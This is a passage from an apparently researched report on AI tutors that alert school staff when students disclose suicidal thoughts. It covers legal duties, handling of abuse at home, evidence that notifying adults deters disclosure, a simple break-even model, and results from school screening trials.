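Courts have considered whether schools are liable when staff learn that a student may be suicidal and don't tell the parents. The best-known case is *Eisel v. Board of Education of Montgomery County*, which Maryland's highest court decided in 1991. Nicole Eisel was 13 when she died in a suicide pact with another girl. Friends had reported that she was talking about killing herself. Two school counselors asked her about it, she denied it, and they didn't tell her father.

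A Maryland court ruled that school counselors who are on notice of a student's suicidal intent have a duty to use reasonable means to try to prevent the suicide, such as warning a parent. Because the stakes were so high, the court reasoned, even a fairly remote possibility of suicide could create the duty. School counselors' ethics code now uses very similar language. The ruling let the father's case go to trial but didn't find that the counselors had been careless. It is binding only in Maryland, and courts elsewhere have often been reluctant to hold schools responsible for a suicide.

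The Idaho case *Brooks v. Logan* (1995) is closer to the student with the essay. The parents of a boy who had died by suicide sued over a journal he had kept for his English class, and the state's supreme court let the claim go forward. Idaho's legislature then passed a law under which teachers have no duty to warn about a student's suicidal tendencies unless they know of direct evidence, such as an unambiguous written statement.

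If a tool emails a teacher a student's message saying "I'm going to kill myself", the school will probably struggle to argue that it had no notice of the risk. It is uncertain how a court would treat an email that nobody opened until Monday. A district that turns on alerts without assigning anyone to read them may therefore be worse off legally than one that never bought the software, and its students are no safer.

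Some states give schools less choice about whom to tell. Nova Southeastern University's *Florida School Toolkit for K-12 Educators to Prevent Suicide* instructs schools to notify the parents of every student they suspect is suicidal. The only exception is when staff suspect abuse, in which case they must call the state's child protection agency.

### Students who are adults

FERPA rights pass from parent to student when the student turns 18 or starts college. In a senior-year class, then, only some students' parents may be able to demand the tutor's chat transcripts. Teachers and software are unlikely to keep track of birthdays, so a counselor should check the student's age before calling home.

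Colleges may still tell parents in some circumstances. The San Mateo County Community College District lists several, including when there is a health or safety emergency or when the parents claim the student as a dependent for tax purposes. Staff can also pass on what they personally saw or heard, because FERPA protects records. This doesn't cover what they learn from an alert, since that comes from a record.

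Universities also have a weaker duty to act. In *Nguyen v. MIT* (2018), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a university must take reasonable steps when it actually knows that a student has recently attempted suicide or has stated an intention to. The university should first follow its own suicide prevention protocol or get the student to clinical care. If it has no protocol and the student refuses care, it should alert the student's emergency contact. The court didn't expect staff who aren't clinicians to detect intentions that a student hasn't expressed.

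A college tutor should probably offer the student help first and contact family only if the danger is serious and the student refuses help. If an adult student mentions feeling hopeless, the counseling center should contact them, generally without telling their parents.

### Britain, the EU and the new chatbot laws

Schools in England work under *Keeping children safe in education*, statutory guidance that the education department revises regularly. Staff should never promise a child that they will keep a report of abuse secret. They take concerns to the designated safeguarding lead, a trained senior member of staff whom every school must have and who decides what happens next. American schools have no exact equivalent, which is partly why their alerts go to the teacher who assigned the essay.

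The same department published safety expectations for generative AI products in January 2025 and revised them as standards in January 2026. Products for schools should alert staff when a student seems to disclose a safeguarding concern. The revision added mental health, so products should now also detect signs of distress and direct students to human help. The standards aren't law, but schools can use them to reject a product.

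Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and the European Commission's guidelines exclude systems that analyze only written text. The ban therefore doesn't cover a tutor that analyzes only what a student writes. A tutor that listens to a student's voice for sadness would need the safety exception, which the Commission interprets narrowly.

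Several US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which are designed to meet a person's social needs. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026, and Washington and Oregon passed theirs in 2026. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. A plain math tutor probably isn't a companion under these laws, though one with a name, a personality and a memory of past conversations might be.

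These laws require the chatbot to give the user a crisis number but impose no general duty to tell a parent or school. So far, legislators have treated chatbots more like helplines than school counselors. Since August 2025, Illinois has barred companies from offering therapy through AI, so a district there should have a lawyer check any tutor that does more than ask a safety question and make a referral.

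### When home is the danger

Suppose the student with the essay is 15 and types that they don't want to live anymore. Three messages earlier, they wrote that their stepfather hits them when he drinks and that he will be home tonight. The tutor sends an alert about the last message at 2 p.m.

A staff member who reads only the flagged sentence and follows the usual rule will phone home, and the stepfather may answer. In this case, sending less information does harm. The trained person who responds needs the whole recent conversation, though most other people should see almost none of it. A good alert would begin with any mention of fear or violence at home.

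The counselor should find the student first and stay with them. School counselors must report suspected child abuse to child protective services, and reasonable suspicion is enough, so the counselor doesn't have to establish whether the stepfather did it. FERPA's emergency exception lets the school tell that agency whatever it needs to know about the suicide risk. Under Florida's rule, too, a report replaces the call home when abuse is suspected.

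Deciding whether to involve the mother is harder, because she may be able to protect her child or may tell her husband everything. The student probably knows best, so the counselor should ask who at home feels safe and whether there is a grandparent or aunt who could help. It makes sense to agree with child protective services on who will contact the mother, and when, before anyone does. If nobody safe can take the student by the end of the day, the counselor stays with them until the agency or, as a last resort, the police can take them.

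Most students who dread a call home fear disappointment, a shouting match, losing their phone, or a parent finding out that they are gay. None of these fears is enough by itself to keep a suicide risk from parents, who usually have to watch over their child that night. But the counselor can choose what to tell them. To keep their daughter safe, parents need to hear "Your daughter is having thoughts of suicide, and she needs to see someone tomorrow," but they don't need to know who she has a crush on. If the student expects violence or being thrown out, the counselor should report it as possible abuse.

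Federal pressure makes this judgment harder. In March 2026 the Supreme Court sided with parents who objected to California's policies against telling them about a child's gender transition at school without the child's consent, finding that the parents were likely to win on their constitutional claims (Congressional Research Service, 2026). American law generally presumes that parents act in their child's best interests, though the Congressional Research Service's *Parental Rights and Student Gender Transitions at School* notes that the Court has never treated their discretion as absolute. A counselor who delays a call home for safety reasons should write down those reasons and report the suspected abuse the same day.

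A parent who keeps their legal rights can ask for the chat transcript weeks later, and some products let a parent with a linked account find it without asking anyone. The district should check for linked accounts as soon as it suspects abuse, and have its lawyer review any request for the transcript before staff answer. The counselor shouldn't promise the student that their parents will never read what they wrote.

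A student who isn't safe at home can tell an adult at school and ask to talk before anyone calls home. In the United States, the Childhelp hotline at 1-800-422-4453 takes calls about abuse at any hour, including from children.

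## Whether notifying adults deters students from disclosing

A notice that adults can read the chat will stop some students from writing anything personal. If enough of them hold back, a tutor that notifies the school could help fewer students than one that only replies. Researchers have measured this kind of deterrence in teenagers and soldiers, but apparently never with an AI tutor. Their results range from no detectable drop in disclosure to a near-total one.

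### How far disclosure drops

The largest drop comes from a 2003 study of 12- to 17-year-olds by Lothen-Kline and colleagues, as reported in *Observational research with adolescents* (Ruiz-Canela, Lopez-del Burgo and colleagues, 2013). When the researchers promised confidentiality, 8% of the teenagers reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 1% when the researchers said they would share the information with parents. Taken at face value, seven out of eight teenagers who would have reported suicidal thoughts confidentially did not report them when told their parents would be informed.

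In *Using The Case-Study Methodology to Teach Ethics to Public Health Students*, Howard, Lothen-Kline and Boekeloo (2004) describe a long trial in which their team noticed that a small number of teenagers had answered yes to a question about suicidal thoughts. The ethics boards overseeing the trial required the researchers to break confidentiality in such cases. After the team rewrote its consent form to say so, reports of suicidal thoughts fell.

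The team changed the form partway through, so the two groups joined at different times and may have differed in other ways. The teenagers also had little to gain by saying yes to a research questionnaire. A student who types the same thing to a tutor may be looking for help, and so may be more willing to accept that adults will be notified.

*Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997), a randomized trial in California, found a much smaller effect, though on a milder question. In the trial, 562 students at three suburban high schools listened to a recording of a doctor's visit in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised confidentiality with limits, or didn't mention it. Afterward, 72% of those who heard the complete promise said they would go back to that doctor, compared with 62% of those who heard the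 limited one. The limits deterred about one in seven of the students who would otherwise have returned.

The same trial has a more encouraging result for schools that want to be honest. Only 53% of students would return to a doctor who didn't mention confidentiality, nine points fewer than would return to one who explained its limits. The gap could be chance, so hearing about the limits was no worse than hearing nothing, and possibly better. Willingness to talk about sex, drugs or mental health also rose, from 39% with no promise to 46.5% with either kind of promise. But the students were imagining a visit to the doctor, and the researchers didn't ask them about suicide.

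*The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts* (2015) asked 789 National Guard members about their own suicidal thoughts on two forms. Participants knew that only one form could lead to a referral to military clinicians. On the private form, 9.4% reported current suicidal thoughts, compared with 6.0% on the form that could lead to a referral, a drop of 36%. About 46 people reported the thoughts only on the private form, but about 18 did so only on the other, so some people were probably answering inconsistently. Everyone also answered the forms in the same order. The results may not carry over to teenagers, who mostly worry about their parents rather than their careers, as soldiers do.

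The review *Effectiveness of emergency department-based and initiated youth suicide prevention interventions* describes a trial in which researchers randomly varied what 245 teenagers seeking emergency care heard before they filled in a suicide risk questionnaire. Some learned that a trained person would follow up with them face to face, and the researchers expected this group to disclose less. The two groups' average scores were about the same, although the effect differed between teenagers whose families received public assistance and those whose families didn't. The trial was small and could easily have missed a modest effect.

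These studies are too different to average, but the drop in disclosure was largest when parents would find out, smaller when an employer's clinicians would, and undetectable when the teenager would only get a conversation. If that pattern holds for AI tutors, deterrence depends more on whom the tutor notifies than on whether it notifies anyone.

### What young people say they fear

In surveys, people who have hidden suicidal thoughts also cite their parents as a reason. Fox, Bettis and colleagues (2021) recruited over 1,000 American teenagers through Instagram for *Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings*. All had been in mental health treatment and had a history of self-injury or suicidal thoughts or attempts. Their most common reason for not being honest with both therapists and pediatricians was worry that the professional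 would tell their parents. Fear of being hospitalized and of worrying their parents also ranked high. They were more likely to disclose when asked directly, but 17% to 36% of those asked by mental health professionals still hid it, depending on the behavior.

In the consent-form study, the share of teenagers who disclosed fell by seven percentage points, from 8% to about 1%. Fox and colleagues cite the study as showing that teenagers were 7% less likely to disclose, which makes the effect sound trivial.

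Young Australians gave similar answers in *Non-disclosing youth* (McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 513 people aged 16 to 25 who had both had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional in the past year. Of those who answered the question, 39% had never told the professional about the thoughts. Among these 191 people, 70% said they were concerned that it wouldn't stay confidential, and about a third said the professional had never asked. Of the whole sample, 66% said they would be more likely to tell if they knew the information would stay private, and 54% said they would be if they were asked.

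People's predictions about their own behavior are weaker evidence than what they do, and both samples were mostly female volunteers from social media. But *Confidentiality in health care* (1993) had a similar finding. A quarter of the 1,295 high school students it surveyed said they would go without health care in some situations if their parents might find out.

Monitoring by schools seems to have a similar effect on ordinary writing. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, about six in ten students at schools with monitoring software agreed that they didn't share their true thoughts or ideas because they knew someone was monitoring them online. The question covers all topics, from politics to gossip, so it doesn't measure how many suicidal students stay quiet.

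It would matter a lot if the students who hold back were also the ones in most danger, but the evidence on this conflicts. In a national study of adolescents described by NEJM Clinician, boys who had avoided health care because of confidentiality concerns were more likely than other boys to have had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide. In McGillivray and colleagues' sample, the people who had not told their clinician about their suicidal thoughts had milder thoughts on average, and 28% of them had attempted suicide, compared with 59% of those who had told. Perhaps people with severe thoughts are more afraid of the consequences of disclosing but also find their thoughts harder to hide, especially after an attempt. Neither study shows which students a notice on a school chatbot would deter from disclosing.

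### Moving to another chatbot

A student who won't confide in the school's AI tutor can write to a different chatbot on their phone. No study seems to have tracked whether students move from monitored chats to unmonitored ones, but there are reasons to expect that they would.

*When Self-Reliance Is Not Safe* (Labouliere, Kleinman and Gould, 2015) studied students from the New York trial of suicide questions. About one in six said they had solved their problems on their own "all of the time" in the past month. Of these students, 13.6% had serious suicidal thoughts or a past attempt, compared with 5.7% of the others. They turned to parents and friends less often than other students, and slightly more often to internet forums, chat rooms and online support groups. But the students answered in the early 2000s, when a chat room was the closest thing to a chatbot, and finding an anonymous listener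 has become much easier since.

Survey researchers have long known that people often admit more about sensitive subjects when they type answers into a computer than when they face an interviewer. This may be part of why students confide in AI tutors. The effect probably depends on believing that no person is reading, and an honest notice about alerts removes that belief.

Many students could avoid a tutor that notifies adults without changing their habits, since the Securly data showed far more use of ChatGPT at school than of educational tools such as MagicSchool. A student who turns to a general chatbot may get a decent reply, since the large assistants have become better at handling these conversations, and a parent may get an alert if the family has linked its accounts. That is better than telling nobody, but the school won't hear about it, and the student may end up using a companion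 app that responds badly.

### Disclosing in order to be noticed

Some students write to a chatbot *because* an adult might read their messages. EdSurge's *With Teens Comfortable Confiding in AI, Should Schools Embrace It* describes Brittani Phillips, a counselor in Putnam County, Florida, whose middle school students use a wellbeing chatbot called Alongside outside school hours. Phillips receives the alerts and tells students that their chats are confidential until they can't be. After a "severe" alert about an eighth grader, she spent the evening on the phone with his mother and also called the police. The boy is now in ninth grade and makes a point of greeting Phillips in the hallway.

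By February of the following school year, Phillips had received 19 severe alerts from a tool with 393 active users. Some students had set off more than one, so at most 5% of users were involved. The stated limit on confidentiality didn't silence everyone, though these figures don't show how many students stayed quiet. A few students, usually boys, typed alarming things that weren't true to see whether Phillips would follow up. Phillips thinks some were testing whether anyone cared and others just found it funny, and says that fewer try it each year. Students who check whether an adult is listening may have a reason to want to know, though school staff could easily treat their messages as a nuisance.

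Other evidence fits this. In McGillivray and colleagues' survey, about half of those who had told a professional did so because they worried that their suicidal thoughts wouldn't go away and wanted help managing them. Danzo and colleagues interviewed 20 teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behavior, and nearly all were comfortable with their doctor asking about suicide or thought it important. Several took the question as a sign of caring. But they also feared their parents' reactions and losing some of their independence, and one described "debating whether you should lie or not".

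A tutor that promises to tell nobody fails students who want an adult to notice. No study has counted how many students want this.

### A break-even point

A simple model helps to weigh these responses against each other. Suppose 100 students would tell a tutor about suicidal thoughts if the tutor never told anyone else. Each gets some benefit, *r*, from the reply alone, such as feeling heard or learning whom to call. If the tutor also notifies an adult who responds well, each student who still discloses gets an additional benefit, *n*. But a share of the 100 students, *d*, would not disclose because they know the tutor notifies an adult, and for now assume they get no benefit.

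Without notification, the total benefit is 100 × *r*. With it, the total is 100 × (1 − *d*) × (*r* + *n*). Notifying does more good when the second total is larger, which works out to:

*d* < *n* / (*r* + *n*)

If the adult's response helps a student as much as the reply does (*n* = *r*), notifying does more good than not notifying as long as it deters fewer than 50% of students. If the adult's response helps only a quarter as much, the break-even point is 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%.

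The formula also works backward. Given a level of deterrence, it shows how much good the notification must do to make up for the students it loses. Here are the four studies, on the bold assumption that students would react to a tutor in the same way:

| Study | Who might find out | Share deterred | Benefit notification must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent-form change | Parents | 88% | More than 7 times *r* |
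| National Guard | Military clinicians | 36% | More than 0.57 times *r* |
| California recordings | Unspecified, through limits on a doctor's promise | 14% | More than 0.16 times *r* |
| Emergency care | A trained person who follows up | No overall drop found | Any benefit at all |

Nobody has measured *r* or *n* for a school chatbot, so we can't settle the question with the model alone, but it does clarify what people disagree about. People will accept a lot of deterrence if they think a chatbot's sympathy is worth very little, but hardly any if they think schools respond badly.

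Notification can add a great deal when adults don't know about a student's suicidal thoughts, but it adds less when they already do. In a Philadelphia study of more than 5,000 adolescents and their parents, half the parents of teenagers with suicidal thoughts didn't know about them (Psychiatric News, 2019). *A qualitative analysis of participant experiences with universal school-based depression screening* (Sekhar, Hivner et al., 2022) reports interviews with staff who had taken part in a depression screening trial in Pennsylvania high schools. They said many of the students the trial identified were already in treatment or known to the school.

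Assuming that deterred students get nothing makes notification look worse than it is. If a friend or another chatbot gives them half as much help as the reply would have, and *n* equals *r*, the break-even point rises from 50% to 67%. If what they find elsewhere harms them by the same amount, it falls to 40%. It also falls if the students who hold back are the ones the reply would have helped most. If they would have gained twice as much from it as the others, notifying is worthwhile only if it deters fewer than a third of students.

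Some students write because they want an adult to notice, and each one who would not have written otherwise offsets one who stays away. If a school loses 30 of every 100 students who would have written and gains 10 others, its net deterrence is 20%, which is the figure to compare with the break-even point.

The model also leaves out students who were never at risk. False alarms burden these students, so a school should want notification to be well above the break-even point.

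### Different rules for different danger

Averages hide the most important difference, which is between a student who is about to act and one who sometimes wishes they weren't here.

When a student is in immediate danger, a person who reaches them in time can help far more than a chatbot's reply can. If *n* is nine times *r*, notifying is the better policy as long as it deters fewer than 90% of the students who would otherwise disclose, and even the consent-form study found less deterrence than that. In real emergencies, the ratio may well be larger than nine.

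For passing thoughts, a kind reply and the name of a counselor may do much of the good that anyone can do that day. If notifying an adult adds only a tenth as much, it does more harm than good once it deters more than 9% of these students from disclosing, and the mild warning in the California recordings deterred more than that. A student who mentions a passing thought in October and gets a good response may also write again in March when things are worse, and an adult most needs to see that second message.

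So a tutor should always notify someone about immediate danger, whatever the student prefers, and be much slower to tell parents about passing thoughts of suicide. Software can't yet make that distinction reliably, since even the best model in the test on Reddit posts often misjudged the level of risk. A trained person has to make it, so one counselor will probably need to see both kinds of message. The counselor can then decide what to tell parents, although professional codes and some state rules favor telling them even when the risk seems remote. Those rules may be right for a student who has already confided in a counselor, but they don't help a student who stays away because of them.

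Students also have to understand the distinction for it to reduce deterrence. A student with passing thoughts of suicide who believes that any mention of them brings the police will stay silent even if the actual policy is sensible.

Crisis lines have faced the same choice and disagree about it. Counselors at 988 try to agree with the caller on a way to stay safe, but can send emergency services without consent if they believe that someone is in immediate danger and nothing else will work. They do this in a small minority of contacts. Trans Lifeline, a hotline run by transgender people for transgender people, doesn't send emergency services without the caller's consent, because its founders believed that fear of the police keeps people from calling. Both policies make sense under the model. Trans Lifeline's callers may be unusually easy to deter and unusually likely to have a bad encounter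 with the police, which would make *d* higher and *n* lower. No published comparison seems to show which policy saves more lives. A school has less freedom than a hotline because it is responsible for children and knows who they are.

### When the response does no good

If nobody acts on an alert, *n* is zero and so is the break-even point. Deterring even one student from disclosing then makes notification worse than a tutor that only replies. A district that tells students it is monitoring them, but sends the alerts to an inbox nobody reads, deters as many students as it would if staff responded, and the alerts help no one.

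If the school's response harms students, *n* is negative, and notification does worse than a reply alone even if it deters nobody. Suppose a school's usual response undoes half the good that the reply did (*n* = −0.5*r*). If all 100 students still write, the total benefit drops from 100*r* to 50*r*, and better software only makes the harm happen sooner. Unnecessary involuntary hospitalization can have this effect, and so can outing a student to an unsupportive family. A district that can't say what happens after an alert has no basis for thinking that its *n* is positive.

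A bad response also makes students less likely to disclose later. Nearly half of Fox and colleagues' participants said that a mental health professional had told a parent about their self-injury or suicidal thoughts without permission, or had forced them to tell a parent themselves. Those who had only had such experiences were the most likely to say they later hid things from a therapist, and the least likely to expect to disclose again. Some of this may have other causes, because therapists may override a teenager's wishes more often when the danger is greater or the family is already in conflict. But the pattern is unsurprising, and because students talk to each other, one badly handled alert can probably also deter the student's friends from disclosing.

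### Ways to lose fewer students

Clear notice to students comes first, because without it a school is relying on them not finding out about the alerts. Secret alerts won't deter students from disclosing until one of them gets a surprise visit, and then the school loses the trust of everyone who hears about it. The California trial suggests that explaining the limits of confidentiality reduces disclosure little compared with saying nothing. *A Matter of Trust*, a review of confidentiality in the treatment of young people, reports that even brief conversations about confidentiality seem to make adolescents more willing to talk about sensitive subjects. It also cites research in which most adolescents had never had such a conversation with their mental health provider.

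A notice should also describe what usually happens. "Ms. Ortiz will come and talk with you" tells students to expect a conversation, as in the emergency trial, while "we may inform your parents and the authorities" sounds more like the consent form that was associated with a drop from 8% to 1%. The softer wording is acceptable only if Ms. Ortiz does come first. If state rules mean a call home will follow, the notice has to include that, and it can add that the student will have a say in how the call goes.

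Fox and colleagues' data best support asking the student whom to tell. Teenagers whose therapists had told parents only with the teenager's permission, or had helped the teenager tell them, mostly reported no effect on their symptoms or relationships, and many said the experience had made them more open in therapy. A tutor could likewise offer a short list of adults at the school and ask, "Who would you be most comfortable talking to?" If the student answers "nobody" and the danger doesn't seem immediate, the tutor can leave the question open and pass the message only to the counselor named in the notice. If the danger does seem immediate, the tutor should tell someone anyway and let the student know.

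Students in Sekhar and colleagues' interviews wanted to hear about a positive screening result before their parents did, and to talk it over with school staff first. An AI tutor can tell the student that it is contacting the counselor, and why, just before it sends the alert, so that the student doesn't first learn of it from an adult. In an emergency it should do both at once, because the message might frighten the student into closing the laptop.

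Sending the alert to a counselor instead of the class teacher also seems likely to help. The students in those interviews were comfortable with the counselor seeing their results, though the evidence is thin, since there were only seven of them, all girls. They also said they would rather involve a teacher or a sibling than a parent, so the list of adults should let students choose a teacher, as some would. But a student who has to sit in class with whoever read the chat has an extra reason to say nothing. Choosing a counselor wouldn't remove every privacy concern either, since 68% of students in the 1993 survey had concerns about the privacy of a school health center.

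Some parents will object to being told less. Sekhar and colleagues cite a national survey in which 93% of parents wanted to know about a positive result from a school depression screening. If the school delays the call by an hour so that a counselor can talk with the student first, most of these parents still get what they want, and the student has some say in the call.

None of these designs has been tested in a trial with a school chatbot, and schools could run one fairly cheaply. A district could randomly assign students to different versions of the notice and count the disclosures that counselors judge to be genuine. The trial would need about 1,900 students in each group to reliably detect a difference if 5% of students disclosed under the better notice and the other notice deterred 36% of them. Five percent is roughly the highest disclosure rate that Putnam County's alerts could represent.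 The trial would need more students if the district assigned whole classes instead of individual students. Every version would have to be truthful, and every student who wrote something worrying would get the same response whichever notice they had seen.

A student who is keeping quiet because they dread a call home can ask a counselor, "What would you have to tell my parents?" before saying anything about themselves. They can also call or text 988.

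## What school screening programs have achieved

An alert helps a student only if it leads to something useful, such as a conversation, closer attention from a parent or an appointment. Nobody seems to have published figures on how often alerts from AI tutors do this. The closest evidence comes from school screening programs, which also give staff a list of students to help. In several programs, researchers followed the listed students to see who entered treatment.

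School screening and AI tutor alerts aren't exactly comparable. A student whose message sets off an alert may be more willing to accept help than one who filled in a questionnaire, because they chose to write it, or they may be upset that someone read it.

### Eighteen extra names for one extra treatment

The SHIELD trial, reported in *Screening in High Schools to Identify, Evaluate, and Lower Depression Among Adolescents* (Sekhar, Schaefer and colleagues, 2021), compared two ways of finding students with signs of depression among 12,909 students in 14 Pennsylvania high schools. In each school, two randomly chosen grades out of four filled in the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire that took most students a little over a minute. In the other two grades, staff referred students only if they noticed worrying behavior, as usual.

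Either way, the names went to the school's Student Assistance Program, which decided who needed follow-up. Every Pennsylvania school must have this program, a team of trained staff and people from mental health agencies. Any answer that suggested suicidal thoughts went to school staff the same day, whatever the student's total score.

| Step | Screened grades (6,473 students) | Usual referral (6,436 students) | Difference |
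|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as possibly depressed or suicidal | 1,026 | 200 | 826 |
| Team confirmed a need for follow-up | 233 | 64 | 169 |
| Started treatment or another recommended service | 80 | 35 | 45 |

Screening roughly doubled the odds that a student would start treatment (odds ratio 2.1, 95% confidence interval 1.4 to 3.1). But it flagged 826 extra students for 45 extra treatment starts, or about 18 for each extra student who started treatment. One more student started treatment for every 144 in the screened grades.

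Of the 200 students whom staff identified through usual referral, 17.5% started treatment, compared with 7.8% of those identified in the screened grades. That makes sense, since a student whose trouble is visible to a teacher probably has more serious problems and already has someone at the school who cares. The rate for alerts about something a student wrote may fall between the two. If it were no higher than in the screened grades, about 8 of every 100 flagged students would start treatment.

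"Treatment" could mean as little as one recommended service, such as a follow-up session at school. The researchers didn't measure whether students felt better afterward or whether fewer attempted suicide.

Under usual referral, staff identified Black students at higher rates than other students, but the gap closed when everyone answered the same questions. Sekhar and colleagues think universal screening may reduce racial bias in referrals. Software that reads students' writing doesn't automatically have this benefit, because it doesn't ask everyone the same questions.

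### Where the students dropped out

In the screened grades, 1,941 students (30%) never got the questionnaire. The pandemic closed schools before 883 of them could take it, and another 653 were absent or late on the day of the screening. Absence can be a sign of trouble, so a program that screens on one morning probably misses some of the students who most need it. An AI tutor that students also use at home could reach a few of them.

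The biggest drop came at the next step, when school teams did not confirm 929 of the 1,226 students identified across both groups as needing follow-up. In more than 80% of those cases, the records show that staff met the student or made a referral directly, but show nothing after that. Some of these students probably got help that the trial never counted, so the true number who started treatment is likely higher than the 80 the trial counted. Others were false alarms, since earlier research on adolescents found that only about 15% of those who score above the questionnaire's cutoff have major depression.

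That left 297 students whom the teams thought needed help, and 180 of them did not start the recommended treatment. The school couldn't get a parent's permission for 81, another 61 were already in treatment, 20 refused, and 18 had other reasons. Excluding the 61 already in treatment, about half the students started treatment, and lack of permission accounted for two-thirds of those who didn't.

Parents mostly accepted the screening itself. Only 2% opted their child out, although 40% did at the smallest school (27 of 67 students). So a family could accept the screening and still never agree to treatment. Sekhar and colleagues suspect that parents are less willing to agree to treatment when their child is doing all right at school. Schools would face the same obstacle after an AI alert, since knowing about a student's distress doesn't give them permission to treat it. A student waiting for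 a parent's consent can still call or text 988 without anyone's permission.

The trial also relied on an opt-out letter, which the Education Department's August 2026 interpretation no longer accepts.

One school left SHIELD after a single day of screening, having reached 82 students, about 3% of its enrollment. It said the work took too much staff time. If its students resembled those elsewhere, screening flagged fewer than 20 of them that day and would have flagged perhaps 200 more. The 14 schools that stayed had volunteered and felt that their teams could handle more referrals. SHIELD's results therefore describe fairly well-prepared schools, whereas districts that turn on an AI tutor's alerts go through no such selection.

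### Students at risk of suicide

The SHIELD trial tested depression screening, but the last question on its questionnaire covers thoughts of death or self-harm. *Adolescent Suicide Risk Screening* (Sekhar, Batra and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed the trial data, counting any answer to that question other than "not at all" as a sign of suicide risk. Students in the screened grades had 7.1 times the odds of being identified as at risk, 7.8 times the odds of needing follow-up, and 4.0 times the odds of starting treatment.

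The fourfold increase is larger than the twofold one in the main trial, but it starts from a very small number. Its confidence interval runs from 2.0 to 7.9, which is wide enough to suggest that something like 40 at-risk students started treatment in the screened grades and 10 in the others. The gain is real but amounts to about 30 students across 14 schools. The researchers also expect that questions designed specifically for suicide risk would do better, but the trial didn't test this.

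Other trials of school screening have had conflicting results. In an earlier one, with 656 students at four Pennsylvania high schools, screened students were more likely to get a referral and to reach mental health services. A 2017 trial by Guo, Kim, Bear and Lau in California middle schools found that depression screening had no effect on whether students started treatment. Sekhar and colleagues point out that it was smaller than SHIELD, with younger students, and that many of them were Asian American, a group less likely to use mental health care. The California team also counted the top 20% of scores at each school as positive, so a school with few depressed students flagged the same share as a school with many. This probably made the screening less effective. The trials suggest that screening can get more students into treatment where a working team is in place to follow up, and may have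 no effect where the flagged students are poorly chosen or the families are hard to reach.

Kaess, Schnyder and colleagues (2020), in *Twelve-month service use, suicidality and mental health problems of European adolescents*, note that school programs have identified anywhere from 4% to 45% of students as at risk of suicidal behavior. Soneson, Howarth and colleagues (2020), in *Feasibility of School-Based Identification of Children and Adolescents*, describe a program that flagged 29% of 1,323 high school students, though it had deliberately included many with poor attendance and grades. At a middle school with another program, staff referred 10% of screened students to treatment in the first year and 2.4% in the second, when they mostly screened new students. Soneson and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of whether schools can manage this kind of work and rated most of them weak in design.

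### When students don't come to the interview

The European study SEYLE screened 12,395 students in 11 countries by questionnaire, and 516 of them (4.2%) reported a suicide attempt or serious thoughts of suicide in the past two weeks. Researchers tried to contact all 516 immediately, usually by phoning both the student and the parents, to offer an interview with a mental health professional. They reached almost 80%, but only 194 of the 516 (38%) came to the interview. Most of the others were unwilling.

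A year later, 362 of the 516 students filled in another questionnaire. Only 45 of them (12%) had received therapy, medication or advice from a health professional since the screening. Even among the students whom an interviewer had referred for treatment, three in four reported no such care.

Students who attended the interview were more likely to have used care than those who did not (19% compared with 8%). But students chose whether to attend, and those who did may have already wanted help. In 2009, Madelyn Gould, who ran the New York safety trial, published a follow-up study of the services at-risk students used after school screening. According to Kaess and colleagues, it suggested that a referral after two-stage screening can help students reach mental health care. Their own results also suggest this, but hardly any of the European students ended up in care.

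France did much better at the interview stage. Kahn, Tubiana and colleagues (2015) report in *Important Variables When Screening for Students at Suicidal Risk* that 215 of 229 invited students (94%) came to the interview. The interviews took place at school, usually in the nurse's office. Both parents had agreed in writing to a possible interview before the study started, so nobody had to phone them first. Afterward, the clinician called the parents with the student in the room and told them the outcome without the details.

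The comparison is imperfect because French families who wouldn't sign consent forms never entered the study, and many of the students invited weren't suicidal. They had scored high on at least one of 13 scales, which covered problems such as drinking, bullying and too much screen time. But across SEYLE, sites that held interviews in schools had better attendance than those that used clinics. A school that plans to act on AI alerts could ask parents at the start of the year whether a counselor may talk with their child if something comes up, and hold that talk at school.

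The French figures also show the problem with screening too broadly. Of 235 students screened on all 13 scales, 168 (71%) scored high on at least one, and clinicians referred 38 for treatment. Kahn and colleagues argue that interviewing the others was still worthwhile, citing research in which people with false-positive results had more trouble in daily life than the general population. They may be right, but few schools could interview 71% of the students they screen.

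### Suicidal thoughts often ease without treatment

Most of the suicidal students in SEYLE improved over the year. On average, their suicidal thoughts and depression eased regardless of whether they attended the interview or got professional care. This makes programs hard to judge without a comparison group.

EMPATHY, run in the public schools of Red Deer, Alberta, is the school screening program most like an AI alert followed by a good response. *Initial Findings from a Novel School-Based Program, EMPATHY* (Silverstone, Bercov and colleagues, 2015) reports that the program screened 3,244 students on tablets and that staff had the results within an hour or two. A trained staff member, usually someone the student knew, interviewed those at high risk within two working days, and in more than 90% of cases within 24 hours. Staff then immediately contacted the parents to agree on a safety plan.

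Of the 125 students who were "actively suicidal" by the program's definition at the first screening, only 30 still were twelve weeks later. Among everyone screened, however, the number went from 125 of 3,244 to 104 of 3,228, a difference small enough to be chance. About 74 of the 104 had not been in the original group, either because their suicidal thoughts had appeared or worsened since February or because they had missed the first screening. As in the Philadelphia study, a questionnaire given once a year would miss many such students.

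EMPATHY had no control group because the researchers rightly thought it would be wrong to identify suicidal students and then not help them. But they could have started the program in some schools a few months before the others and compared the two groups in the meantime. Without a comparison, it is unclear whether the program helped a great deal or not at all.

More usefully, it also found that about half of the students it identified as high risk had not previously been a concern to their parents or school staff, and that 151 (30%) of the 503 students offered an online therapy program with a coach took part. Families had only five working days to return the signed consent forms, so paperwork may again have kept some students from taking part.

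### Teaching everyone instead

SEYLE's main trial compared screening with other ways of preventing suicide. The researchers randomly assigned 168 schools, with 11,110 students, to one of four groups. One group trained school staff to recognize warning signs, another gave students a classroom program called Youth Aware of Mental Health, and a third had professionals screen students on the 13 scales and refer those at risk. The control group got only minimal information.

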